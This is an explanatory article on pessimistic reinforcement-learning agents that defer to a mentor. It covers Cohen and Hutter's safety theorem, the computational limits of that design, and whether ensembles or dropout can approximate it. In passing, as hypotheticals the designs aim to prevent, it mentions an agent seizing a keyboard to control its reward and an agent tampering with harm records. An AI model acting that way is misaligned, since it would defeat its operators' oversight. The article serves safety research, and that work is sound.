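# Can ensembles, dropout and conservative offline reinforcement learning stand in for a pessimistic agent's set of hypotheses?

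## How a pessimistic agent with a mentor decides what to do

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent repeatedly picks an action and receives an observation and a number called the reward. It tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. A pessimistic agent rates each plan by the worst outcome that any of its more credible theories of the world predicts, then chooses the plan with the highest rating. Pessimism is appealing mainly because it could help prevent accidents. An ordinary reward maximiser will try something nobody has ever tried if its best guess of the reward is high enough, even though such guesses are least reliable for untried actions.

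Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, formalized the idea and paired the agent with a mentor, either a trusted human or a policy already known to be safe, who picks the action whenever the agent defers. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause an unprecedented event, meaning one that has never happened before in the agent's history, so long as the event is not too hard to compute. Nobody can run their agent on a realistic problem. Anyone who wants its caution in practice has to use a substitute that needs less computation, and it is far from obvious that the proof would still hold for the substitute.

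### World-models, posterior weight and value

At each step $t$, the agent picks an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t}$ is everything before step $t$. A world-model $\nu$ is a hypothesis that takes the history and an action and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. Its predictions can depend on the whole history, so it can describe a world that never resets and never visits the same state twice. Most earlier work on cautious agents assumed a finite set of states instead.

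The agent holds a countable collection of world-models, and the main assumption is that the true world, $\mu$, is somewhere in it. Each world-model starts with a prior weight $w(\nu)$, the probability the agent gives it before seeing any data, and the priors add up to 1. Bayes' rule then turns priors into posterior weights:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) \;\propto\; w(\nu)\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

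A model's weight is its prior multiplied by the probability it assigned to each thing that actually happened, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1. Models that assigned the data a low probability lose weight to models that assigned it a higher one. If two models assigned the same probability to every past step, the ratio of their weights stays the same, however long the history grows.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions from histories. Its value in a world-model is its expected discounted reward,

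$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ only puts the result back on the scale from 0 to 1. A steady reward of 0.5 at every step has value 0.5.

### The worst case over a posterior set

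A number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. At every step, the agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and adds them to the posterior set, $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t$, from the highest weight down until their total weight exceeds $\beta$. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.04, with other models sharing the remaining 0.01. At $\beta = 0.9$, the set contains the first three models. At $\beta = 0.95$, it also includes the fourth, because the first three total exactly 0.95 and the total must exceed $\beta$.

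The pessimistic value of a policy is the lowest value that any member of the set predicts for it. The agent's own policy is the one whose pessimistic value is highest:

$$\pi^{\beta}_t = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$$

For example, a plant controller might be able to open valve A, open valve B, open both, or press a button. Its records include many steps with each valve open alone but none with both open, and nobody has ever pressed the button. Every recorded step gave a reward of 0.5. An ordinary model fitted to these records has to extrapolate to predict the reward for opening both valves, and it happens to predict 0.8 per step. A second world-model, the disaster hypothesis, matches the true world until both valves open and then predicts zero reward forever, and the records can't distinguish it from the first model.

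| Plan | Value in the fitted model | Value in the disaster hypothesis | Pessimistic value with both in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep opening one valve at a time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Open both valves now | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

If the fitted model has a posterior weight of 0.97 and the disaster hypothesis 0.03, an agent that averages over its hypotheses, as Bayesian agents normally do, scores opening both valves at 0.97 × 0.8, or about 0.78, and opens both. A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.95$ does the same, since the fitted model's weight alone exceeds the threshold. With $\beta = 0.98$, the set also includes the disaster hypothesis, so the agent opens only one valve.

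Cohen's Alignment Forum post announcing the work, which shares the paper's title (michaelcohen, 2020, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*), gives an example closer to what worries people about advanced AI. An agent running on a computer in Oxford might hold one theory that its reward tracks how satisfied the human operators are, and another that it tracks which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. Both fit what the agent has observed so far, and under the keyboard theory the best plan is to seize the keyboard. If the operator theory is in the posterior set, seizing the keyboard has a low pessimistic value, because it would not satisfy the operators. Cohen suspects that this sort of good behaviour needs a much lower $\beta$ than the formal guarantee against rare catastrophes does.

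He acknowledges that a higher $\beta$ makes the agent more pessimistic, so it needs more observations before it starts to act for itself. He does not know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to trust.

### When the mentor takes over

An agent that avoids the unfamiliar can't discover on its own that something unfamiliar is good, so it relies on a mentor. The agent keeps a countable collection of mentor-models alongside its world-models. Each mentor-model is a guess at the mentor's policy, and the agent updates the mentor-models' weights only on steps where the mentor acted. At each step, the agent follows this procedure.

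1. Draw one world-model at random, with chances equal to the posterior weights, and draw one mentor-model in the same way.
2. Work out $X$, the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model.
3. Work out $Y$, the highest pessimistic value that any policy can reach.
4. Draw a positive random number $Z$, for instance uniformly between 0 and 2. If $X > Y + Z$, defer.
5. If $Y = 0$, defer regardless of $X$ and $Z$.

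The comparison is deliberately uneven. The agent evaluates its own plans under the worst model in the set, but evaluates the mentor's plan under a single model drawn at random, usually one of the likelier ones. The mentor's plan therefore often looks better than the agent's own best plan, and when it does, the agent asks the mentor.

In the valve example with $\beta = 0.98$, $Y$ is 0.5. Suppose the agent draws the fitted model and a mentor-model that would open both valves. Then $X$ is 0.8, and the agent defers if $Z$ is below the gap of 0.3, which has probability 0.15. If it had drawn a mentor-model that opens only single valves, $X$ would be 0.5, and the agent would act for itself because $Z$ is always positive. If the agent defers and the mentor opens both valves, the next few rewards show which world-model was right, so the agent gains new knowledge by the permitted route of letting the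 mentor go first.

Step 5 covers what happens when every option looks potentially fatal. Suppose a fault leaves the controller with only two moves, the joint opening and the button, and for each move the posterior set contains a hypothesis in which it leads to disaster. Every plan then has a pessimistic value of 0, and the mentor takes over. Cohen and Hutter call this the zero condition. To keep it from recurring forever, they require the operators always to give a reward above some small positive amount, so that the agent thinks zero reward is possible but never sees it. Breaking this rule would invalidate the performance results but not the safety results.

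Two performance results hold with probability 1. In the limit, the value of the agent's policy in the true world is at least that of the mentor's policy, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor goes to zero.

The mentor's policy cannot stay noticeably better than the agent's, for roughly the following reason. Over time, each world-model either comes to predict the consequences of the agent's actual behaviour correctly, or its posterior weight goes to zero. Eventually every model in the posterior set predicts the agent's own future about correctly, so the pessimistic value of the agent's behaviour approaches its real value. If the mentor's policy were still noticeably better, $X$ would keep exceeding $Y$, and the agent would keep deferring with a probability that does not shrink. Each period of deferring would supply data about the mentor's policy until its pessimistic value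 was accurate too, and the agent would then choose that policy itself.

This agreement is limited to situations that the agent or the mentor encounters. If neither ever opens both valves, members of the posterior set can disagree forever about what would happen if both were open. The safety theorem depends on that disagreement.

The agent can also do better than its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give a toy example in which the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, worth 1 and 0.5, and so averages 0.75. In the long run, the agent picks the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of $\beta$. They had wondered whether extreme pessimism would turn the agent into a copy of the mentor, and this example shows that it does not.

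These results hold only in the limit and don't say how long it takes to get there. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, list this as a weakness of the 2020 agent, along with its having only one mentor. Their successor agent has an explicit rate. It drops the minimum over models and is cautious because it believes a large negative reward is possible. The second result, that the probability of deferring goes to zero, still allows infinitely many deferrals, for example if the probability falls like $1/t$. Rohin Shah, summarising the work in a comment under Cohen's post, wrote that the agent queries the mentor finitely many times, but the proof shows this only for queries triggered by the zero condition.

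### Why nobody can run the exact agent

How hard the posterior set is to compute depends on how rich the collection of world-models is. The richest collection that Cohen and Hutter consider holds, roughly speaking, every probabilistic world that a computer program can describe. Prediction with such a collection, weighted towards short programs, is called Solomonoff induction, and AIXI is the agent that maximises expected reward using those predictions. Without its pessimism, the 2020 agent is close to AIXI. Solomonoff induction is incomputable, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) measures how far from computable it is. AIXI is even harder to compute. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that the agent in its default form is not even limit computable, which means that no ordinary program can reach its choices by a series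 of guesses that eventually settles down. Accepting policies within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best one makes the agent limit computable, but this is of little use to a plant controller because the guesses settle at an unknown future time.

The safety theorem assumes that the collection is restricted to world-models that run within set limits of time and memory. A computer can then run each model, but there are still infinitely many of them, so the constant that makes the posterior weights add up to 1 is an infinite sum.

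Cohen and Hutter avoid this problem with a threshold algorithm. It checks models in descending order of prior weight, multiplying each model's prior by the probabilities the model assigned to the whole history to get an unnormalised posterior weight. Multiplying by probabilities can't increase a weight, so the unchecked models together can't weigh more than their total prior weight, which bounds the infinite sum. A checked model's rank is settled once its weight is at least the prior of the next unchecked model. When the models with settled ranks cover more than $\beta$ even in the least favourable case, and the last of them is definitely needed, the algorithm stops and returns that set. Otherwise it checks another model.

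This is correct but impractical at any scale. If the true world-model gave each past observation and reward a probability of 0.9, the product of those probabilities after 1,000 steps would be about $10^{-46}$. The algorithm can't confirm the true model's place until it has checked every model whose prior is larger than that. More data shrinks the product, which makes the search longer.

The computation needed for planning also grows exponentially with the horizon. The companion algorithm looks at every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards out to a horizon of $\log_\gamma \varepsilon$ steps, taking the best action and the worst model at each one. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the horizon is 459 steps, so two actions and ten possible outcomes per step give roughly $10^{597}$ sequences.

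Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is tractable only when the model class is very simple, but they hope that tractable approximations will preserve the results in practice and perhaps even in theory. On the forum, michaelcohen was less hopeful. He wrote that nobody may find an approximation that preserves the safety results, and that the most powerful approximations will probably use the state-of-the-art AI of the time in place of proper Bayesian reasoning. His doctoral thesis, Cohen (2023), *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, identifies more efficient ways of quantifying uncertainty as what is still needed. Six years after the original paper, Ebtekar and Cohen still describe its algorithm as very slow. They suggest adapting existing machine-learning techniques because deep neural networks may succeed by approximating Solomonoff induction, a premise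 they state only as an "if".

Several machine learning techniques might stand in for the agent's set of hypotheses. An ensemble is a group of neural networks trained on the same task from different random starts, and engineers treat disagreement among the networks as a sign of uncertainty. Dropout switches off a random part of a single network on each pass. If it stays on after training, repeated passes give a spread of answers that engineers can use in the same way, with less computation than an ensemble. Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from a fixed record of past behaviour, without new trials, and its conservative variants lower the estimated value of actions that are not in the record.

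In the valve example, all of them start from records in which every step had a reward of 0.5. If the members of an ensemble predict 0.78, 0.8 and 0.83 for opening both valves, the worst case is 0.78, and a controller that relies on it opens both.

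## Why the safety proof depends on an improbable hypothesis

In the valve example, the ensemble opens both valves, but the exact agent with a high enough $\beta$ opens only one because its posterior set contains the disaster hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem is essentially a proof that this hypothesis, or the matching one for another event, stays in the set for the agent's whole life. The proof therefore doesn't cover a substitute that loses the hypothesis.

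### What the theorem promises

An event $E$ is a set of histories that each end in an action. It happens at step $t$ if the history so far, together with the action $a_t$, belongs to that set. "Both valves are open" is an event, and so is "somebody presses the button". The Probably Respecting Precedent theorem says that, with high probability, the agent never makes $E$ happen for the first time:

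$$P\big[\text{at every } t:\ E \text{ has happened before, or } E \text{ does not happen at } t, \text{ or the mentor picks } a_t\big]\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world-model, and $c_E$ is a positive constant that is usually smaller when $E$ takes longer to describe. As $\beta$ approaches 1, so does the bound.

The operators don't have to define $E$ or be able to recognise it when it happens. They only need an upper limit on how hard it is to compute whether it has happened. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so it also keeps the agent from being the first to make a harmless improvement.

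Delayed harm is harder to cover. If opening both valves today bursts a pipe next week, the relevant event is "the agent takes an action that will eventually burst the pipe with probability at least $p$". This is also a valid event, but checking for it may take far more computation than checking whether a pipe has burst.

The guarantee also depends on the mentor, who can still cause $E$. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the system is safe only if the mentor knows what is safe. Cohen replied that the mentor only needs to act safely. For example, a plant operator who, out of habit, has never opened both valves protects the plant as well as one who understands the pressure limits.

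### A false model that the data cannot refute

The proof starts by constructing the disaster hypothesis for $E$, written $\mu_E$, which matches the true world-model $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

The agent's collection has to include $\mu_E$. It holds every world-model that runs within set limits on time and memory. A program for $\mu_E$ can run the program for $\mu$ and check at each step whether $E$ has happened. Because the time spent on these checks adds up, the theorem requires the check at step $t$ to take at most roughly $1/t$ of the time allowed for the whole run. The total then stays within the limits, so $\mu_E$ is in the collection and has a positive prior weight.

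The constant in the theorem is the ratio of the two priors, $c_E = w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$. If the prior halves with each extra bit of program and describing $E$ takes 20 bits, then $c_E$ is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million.

Until $E$ happens, the two models have given identical probabilities to everything, so the ratio of their weights can't change:

$$w(\mu_E\mid h_{<t}) = c_E\,w(\mu\mid h_{<t})$$

This ratio stays the same even after a million steps with one valve open. If the mentor opens both valves and the plant keeps earning reward, the weight of $\mu_E$ immediately drops to zero, and the agent may then open both valves itself.

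### Keeping the true model's weight from collapsing

A fixed ratio is useful only if the weight of $\mu$ does not fall too far. Unlucky data can favour a false model for a while, and if that reduced the weight of $\mu$ by a factor of a thousand, the weight of $\mu_E$ would fall by the same factor.

The proof limits this risk by following the inverse weight, $1/w(\mu\mid h_{<t})$, which grows when the true model loses ground. Write $\xi$ for the agent's overall prediction, the average of all its models' predictions weighted by their posterior weights. When an outcome $x$ occurs, Bayes' rule multiplies the inverse weight by $\xi(x)/\mu(x)$. Since $x$ really does occur with probability $\mu(x)$, the average multiplier is

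$$\sum_x \mu(x)\,\frac{\xi(x)}{\mu(x)} = \sum_x \xi(x) = 1$$

The inverse weight therefore has no tendency to grow. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. (If $\mu$ rules out some outcomes that other models allow, the sum is below 1, which only helps.)

For example, suppose a warning light in the plant comes on with probability 50% under the true model and 90% under a rival model, and the two models start with equal weight. The true model's weight is 0.5, so its inverse is 2. If the light comes on, the weight drops to about 0.36 and the inverse rises to 2.8. If the light stays off, the weight rises to about 0.83 and the inverse falls to 1.2. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected inverse is still 2.

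Doob's martingale inequality then limits the probability that the inverse weight ever reaches $c$ times its starting value to at most $1/c$. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain this with a stock whose price never rises on average. If the price had more than a $1/c$ chance of multiplying by $c$, an investor could make money on average by buying the stock and waiting to sell at that price, which is impossible with such a stock. They also describe the bound as tight.

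With $c = 100$, there is at least a 99% chance that the weight of $\mu$ never falls to a hundredth of its prior. This bound covers the agent's entire life, however long, and holds for any policy. The agent collects lopsided data because it avoids unfamiliar actions, but that doesn't weaken the bound.

### From weight to behaviour

The posterior set always contains more than $\beta$ of the total weight, so the models outside it have a combined weight of less than $1-\beta$. If $\mu_E$ has a weight greater than $1-\beta$, it must therefore be in the set.

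Once the improbable hypothesis is in the set, any plan whose next action causes $E$ has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent prefers a plan with a positive pessimistic value if there is one, and otherwise the zero condition applies and the mentor chooses. Either way, the agent does not cause $E$ by its own action.

Only $\beta$ is left to choose. To keep $\mu_E$ in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent needs $1-\beta \le \delta\,c_E\,w(\mu)$, which is the theorem's bound rearranged.

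One value of $\beta$ protects against many events at once, because the only random part of the argument is whether the weight of $\mu$ stays high enough. If it does, the disaster hypothesis for every event with at least the same $c_E$ stays in the set. Cohen and Hutter also show that, with the same probability, no plan that is about to cause $E$ has a positive pessimistic value, so the agent has no incentive to cause $E$ as a step towards something else.

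### The two assumptions

The safety proof requires the true world-model to be in the collection. If it isn't, $w(\mu)$ is zero and the bound is meaningless. A collection rich enough to make this assumption safe is far too large to compute with. One open problem Bengio and colleagues list is to find bounds that work with partial explanations of the data, so that no single model has to describe the whole world correctly.

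The collection also has to include, for each of its models $\nu$, a version $\nu_E$ that agrees with $\nu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward. Cohen and Hutter guarantee this with limits on time and memory, but they point out that any collection with this property would do.

A designer can easily choose a collection of models that lacks the hypothesis the proof needs. Suppose the plant controller only considers models in which the reward is the sum of a fixed amount for valve A and a fixed amount for valve B. Each valve alone gave 0.5, so every model that fits the records predicts 1.0 for opening both. No value of $\beta$ helps, because there is no pessimistic model to include.

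Bengio and colleagues can assume less than this because they make harm an explicit variable. Each theory gives a probability of harm for each action, and a guardrail rejects an action if any sufficiently credible theory gives it too high a probability. The guarantee only requires the true theory to stay in the credible set, and it has no factor $c_E$. The imitation learner from Cohen and others has a similar requirement. But Bengio and colleagues' approach needs somebody to build a process that supplies information about harm, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent has to be cautious about events that nobody has specified. It relies on a false, improbable model to do that.

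The safety analysis includes a related pair of theories about what a label marks. In one, it marks harm that has occurred, and in the other, harm that somebody has recorded. As long as the recording process works, both theories predict the same labels, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. The agent has a reason not to tamper with the records only if its credible set is large enough to contain both theories.

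### How improbable the hypothesis is

Suppose the operators have let the mentor run the plant for a while, and the true model's weight has reached 0.5. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting the agent after such a period, with the mentor-period posterior as its new prior. If describing $E$ takes 20 bits, $c_E$ is about $9.5\times10^{-7}$ and $\mu_E$'s weight is about $4.8\times10^{-7}$. A 99% chance of lifetime safety then requires $1-\beta$ to be at most about $4.8\times10^{-9}$.

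This is a hundred times smaller than the current weight of $\mu_E$, in case the true model's weight temporarily falls by a factor of up to a hundred.

Now replace the exact set with a sample. Suppose, generously, that each of ten neural networks in an ensemble is an independent draw from the exact posterior. The chance that at least one of them is $\mu_E$ is about one in 210,000. For a 95% chance, the engineers would need about 6.3 million draws. The numbers depend heavily on how long the description of $E$ is:

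| Extra bits to describe $E$ | Weight of $\mu_E$ | Largest $1-\beta$ for 99% lifetime safety | Draws for a 95% chance of including $\mu_E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.016 | $1.6\times10^{-4}$ | about 190 |
| 10 | $4.9\times10^{-4}$ | $4.9\times10^{-6}$ | about 6,100 |
| 20 | $4.8\times10^{-7}$ | $4.8\times10^{-9}$ | about 6.3 million |
| 30 | $4.7\times10^{-10}$ | $4.7\times10^{-12}$ | about 6.4 billion |

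These counts cover only one step. A controller that drew 6.3 million fresh models at every step would probably miss $\mu_E$ at least once within 14 steps, but the theorem requires $\mu_E$ to be among the models drawn every time $E$ is possible. If the true model's weight had fallen by the full factor of a hundred, the count for 20 bits would be about 630 million.

Random sampling is only part of the difficulty. In the 20-bit case, at most about 2.1 million models can weigh as much as $\mu_E$. A program that listed models in exact order of weight would therefore reach $\mu_E$ somewhat sooner than random draws would, but it would still have to list every heavier model first. Bengio and colleagues similarly consider their own credible set much harder to approximate than the posterior. A search aimed directly at models that make the plan look bad could skip most of the list.

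Engineers who already suspected that opening both valves was dangerous could add the disaster hypothesis by hand, but they could also forbid the action, and then they wouldn't need the theorem.

### Other models that predict the same disaster

By counting only $\mu_E$, the sampling calculation underestimates the chance that a sample contains a model that would stop the agent. Other models would also stop it, such as one that predicts a reward of 0.01 after both valves open, or one that describes the weather slightly differently from $\mu$ and predicts the same disaster. In the valve example, any model that assigns a value below 0.5 to opening both valves would make the agent keep to one. A sample needs only one model from this group, so the chance of including one depends on the group's total weight.

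If the group has 26% of the posterior, ten draws have a 95% chance of including at least one member. The disaster hypothesis had only 3% in the original valve example, so ten draws would have about a 26% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% would take 99 draws, which is still a realistic sample size.

The exact agent also benefits, because if the group's total weight is more than $1-\beta$, the posterior set must include at least one of the group's members, even if each has a tiny weight. The theorem's $\beta$ is enough for safety, but a lower one may also be enough.

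The group's weight depends on what kind of models are in it. Giving every model in the collection its own "zero reward after $E$" version adds little weight. If each version has $c_E$ times the weight of its original, all of them together weigh $c_E$, which is $9.5\times10^{-7}$ in the 20-bit case, only twice the weight of $\mu_E$.

Broader hypotheses could add much more weight to the prediction of disaster when A and B open together. "Zero reward once any two valves are open" might take 10 extra bits to describe, and "zero reward after anything new" might take 5, so both would have far more weight than a hypothesis about those two valves alone.

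But broader hypotheses are also easier to refute. If the mentor opens valves A and C together and nothing goes wrong, that refutes the hypothesis about any two valves. Each time the mentor safely does something new, some of the broad hypotheses lose their weight, but the narrow one about A and B is not refuted. The group should therefore have the most weight when the plan is unlike anything on record. It could have very little when the mentor has tried many similar things but never this one, which is also when a fitted model is likely to extrapolate with confidence. The theorem gives no figure for the group's weight beyond that of $\mu_E$.

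An experiment by Bengio and colleagues shows what can happen when many hypotheses predict danger. It used a slot machine with ten arms, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determined which features paid off, and all 1,024 possible lists were equally likely at the start. A reward above a threshold made the machine explode and ended the episode. One guardrail rejected an arm if any hypothesis in the credible set gave too high a chance of explosion. Another rejected an arm if the average chance over the whole posterior was too high.

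Over 10,000 episodes, the averaging guardrail had no deaths when the permitted risk was low. With a medium-sized credible set, the worst-case guardrail performed about the same, sometimes with less reward and more deaths. Because the rewards had normally distributed noise, every arm had some chance of exploding under every hypothesis, so the warning never depended on a single rare one. The experiment supports the total-weight objection for dangers that are possible under every hypothesis, but it doesn't test a danger that only one hypothesis in a million predicts.

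When the credible set was small, the worst-case guardrail usually underestimated the danger of arms whose true chance of exploding was 50%, even though it used the highest estimate in the set.

### Why nobody notices when the hypothesis is gone

The mentor is unlikely to catch the mistakes of an agent that has lost $\mu_E$, because the rule for deferring to the mentor uses the same pessimistic value as the agent's choice of plan.

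In the valve example with $\beta = 0.98$, the agent sometimes deferred because the mentor's plan could be worth 0.8, while the agent's own best pessimistic value, $Y$, was only 0.5. Without the disaster hypothesis, $Y$ rises to 0.8. The mentor's plan then has no advantage, so the probability of deferring drops to zero and the agent opens both valves without asking.

The zero condition fails in the same way. When a fault leaves only the joint opening and the button, $Y$ is 0 as long as the set has a disaster hypothesis for each. If the agent loses only the button's disaster hypothesis, and pressing the button is worth 0.4 in the fitted model, $Y$ becomes 0.4. The mentor's plan can be worth at most 0.8 in the fitted model, so the agent defers with a probability of at most 0.2 when it draws that model. If it doesn't defer, it presses the button, which nobody has ever pressed.

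Ordinary testing would not reveal that $\mu_E$ is missing. Before $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make identical predictions, so an agent without $\mu_E$ predicts held-out data as well as one with it. Engineers could check whether the agent gives some forbidden plans a pessimistic value near zero, but this would only cover events they thought of. A missing hypothesis about any other event would go unnoticed until that event happened.

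### Would a safe enough agent ever act?

Cohen himself had the opposite worry, that at a safe $\beta$ the agent might never become much better than a human. In his summary, Rohin Shah reads Cohen as making a stronger claim, that such an agent may always defer to the mentor and so be useless. Shah still thought the idea valuable, since some pessimism could improve an agent's behaviour even if nobody can make the agent extremely pessimistic.

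Taken literally, "always" conflicts with the result that the probability of deferring goes to zero for any fixed $\beta$ below 1. But that result gives no rate, so the agent could still defer for longer than anybody is willing to wait.

A more pessimistic agent needs fairly few extra observations to rule out a false model that the data can test. Suppose two models start with equal weight, and the false one gives each actual outcome half the probability that the true one does. The false model leaves the posterior set after 7 observations when $\beta = 0.99$, and after 28 when $1-\beta = 4.8\times10^{-9}$.

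Models that the data never test are a bigger problem, because they are never removed from the agent's set. An agent whose $\beta$ protects against every 20-bit catastrophe will also refuse every harmless novelty that takes 20 bits or less to describe, until the mentor has tried it. Whether the agent is still useful depends on how much of its work consists of new combinations of familiar steps, and on whether those combinations count as simple unprecedented events.

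Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a very pessimistic agent could still outperform people. They tentatively suggest that people very often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what those people have observed, so a 99% pessimistic agent should find plenty to improve.

This is plausible, but the theorem guarantees little at 99% pessimism. With $w(\mu) = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.99$, it guarantees only a 36% probability of lifetime safety for an event that takes 5 bits to describe. From 6 bits upwards, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. To match the 20-bit calculation, we would have to ask about patterns that are 99.9999995% likely to be real, and people probably overlook far fewer of those.

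In the slot-machine experiment, when Bengio and colleagues made the credible set very large, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, even when the permitted risk was fairly high. Few episodes ended in an explosion, but the agent earned little reward. It had no mentor to show it which arms were safe, and Bengio and colleagues suggest adding one as a possible remedy.

Cohen's later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, describes too much pessimism as a graceful failure. If an agent keeps deferring, its operators can see this and supply more demonstrations or lower $\beta$. They get no such signal if the agent has lost $\mu_E$.

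The post also proposes making the agent pessimistic about selected questions only. Given a set of labelled truths and lies, the agent could assume the worst about whether it is lying, while remaining neutral about whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. This should make the agent much more useful. But somebody has to choose the questions, and the agent won't be cautious about dangers that nobody thought to include.

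## A toy imitator whose hypotheses can all be checked

The sampling calculation for the valve example used an invented posterior. A better comparison needs a learner small enough for us to compute its exact set of hypotheses, then see how it would have behaved with a handful of samples instead. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) built one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It learns to copy a person, called the demonstrator, in a world that never resets. Its caution comes from the pessimistic agent, which also takes a worst case over its credible hypotheses. Unlike that agent, it doesn't maximise reward, and its hypotheses are about the demonstrator's policy rather than the world.

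### How the imitator picks an action

The imitator learns about its demonstrator models as the pessimistic agent learns about its mentor-models, only from steps where the demonstrator acted. At each step it ranks the models by posterior weight. It keeps a model if that model's weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of all the models down to and including it:

$$\Pi^{\alpha}_t=\Big\{\pi_n:\ w(\pi_n\mid h_{<t})\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_{m\le n}w(\pi_m\mid h_{<t})\Big\}$$

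Here $\pi_n$ is the model with the $n$th largest weight. A smaller $\alpha$ gives a larger set, so $\alpha$ works in the opposite direction to $\beta$. With weights of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.04, setting $\alpha = 0.05$ keeps the first three models and drops the fourth, which has only about 4% of the running total of 0.99. Unlike the pessimistic agent's $\beta$, $\alpha$ caps the size of the set. It can hold at most $1/\alpha$ models, because the $n$th model is no heavier than any above it and so has at most $1/n$ of the running total.

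The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability, $\theta$.

Suppose the imitator has two credible models of a plant operator. In the first, the operator opens valve A 70% of the time and valve B 30%. In the second, the operator opens A 50% of the time, B 45% and both together 5%. The imitator takes each action with the lower of the two models' probabilities, which is 50% for A, 30% for B and 0% for both together. It asks the operator the remaining 20% of the time. It never opens both valves on its own, because in the first model the operator never does.

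If the true demonstrator policy is in the set, the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives an action can't exceed the demonstrator's real probability of choosing it. Including the steps where the imitator asks the demonstrator, the total probability of any action is at most $1+\theta$ times what it would be with the demonstrator in charge.

### What has to stay in the set

This protection requires the true demonstrator policy, $\pi^d$, to stay in the set. Theorem 2 of the paper gives the probability that it always does:

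$$P\big[\pi^d\in\Pi^{\alpha}_t\ \text{at every } t\big]\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\alpha}{w(\pi^d)}$$

The proof uses the same martingale argument as the pessimistic agent's, but the bound has no factor $c_E$ because no false hypothesis has to stay in the set. The true model also gains weight as evidence distinguishes it from the other models, whereas the disaster hypothesis can never gain weight relative to the true world-model. A random sample is therefore much more likely to include the hypothesis the imitator needs.

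But the imitator only aims to behave like its demonstrator, so it inherits the demonstrator's mistakes. It also needs the demonstrator's policy to be in its collection, which Cohen and colleagues admit is unrealistic in many contexts. They recommend setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below the weight $w(\pi^d)$, but they have no general method for estimating that weight.

### Half a million models of a travel agent

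In their toy example, the demonstrator works at a high-end travel agency and chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices: whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a look that suits Instagram. For each client and each feature, the demonstrator says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes twelve unknowns with three possible values each, or $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ demonstrator models. The posterior splits into twelve independent parts, so 36 numbers are enough to compute every model's weight.

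A client quits when the recommendations so far are more than 100 times more likely under some other set of tastes than under the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits the first time a recommended restaurant lacks one. Clients hardly ever quit when the demonstrator is in charge.

Cohen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $10^{-14}$ and ran the imitator for 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. It asked the demonstrator 486.75 ± 52.63 times, and no client quit. The share of steps on which it asked understates how much it relied on the demonstrator, because on most steps nobody needs a restaurant and every model predicts the same empty action. Client 1 alone makes about 8,200 requests in a run, so the imitator referred fewer than 6% of all requests to the demonstrator. The experiment didn't include a less cautious imitator for comparison, so it doesn't show how many clients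 the caution kept from quitting.

If all the models start with equal weight, then by Theorem 2 the chance of ever losing the true demonstrator is at most about 1 in 188 million. The $\alpha$ used here is far smaller than the advice calls for, which is a few orders of magnitude below the true model's weight. An $\alpha$ of $10^{-9}$ would fit that advice and still keep the chance below about 1 in 1,900.

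### One recommendation, worked through

Cohen and colleagues print the posterior weights at step 1,000 of one run. Consider client 2, for whom the demonstrator says yes to vegetarian options with probability 2/3, to a star always, to local specialities with probability 1/3, and to Instagram always. The demonstrator recommends a starred, photogenic restaurant without many vegetarian options or unfamiliar specialities with probability $1/3 \times 1 \times 2/3 \times 1$, or 0.222. Several false models are still in the set:

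| Model of client 2's recommendations | Weight compared with the true model | Probability of this recommendation | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 1 | 0.222 | Yes |
| Vegetarian options at 1/3 | 1 in 260,000 | 0.444 | Yes |
| Specialities at 2/3 | 1 in 4.2 million | 0.111 | Yes |
| Star at 2/3 | 1 in 56 million | 0.148 | Yes |
| Vegetarian options at 1/3, star at 2/3 | 1 in 15 trillion | 0.296 | Yes |
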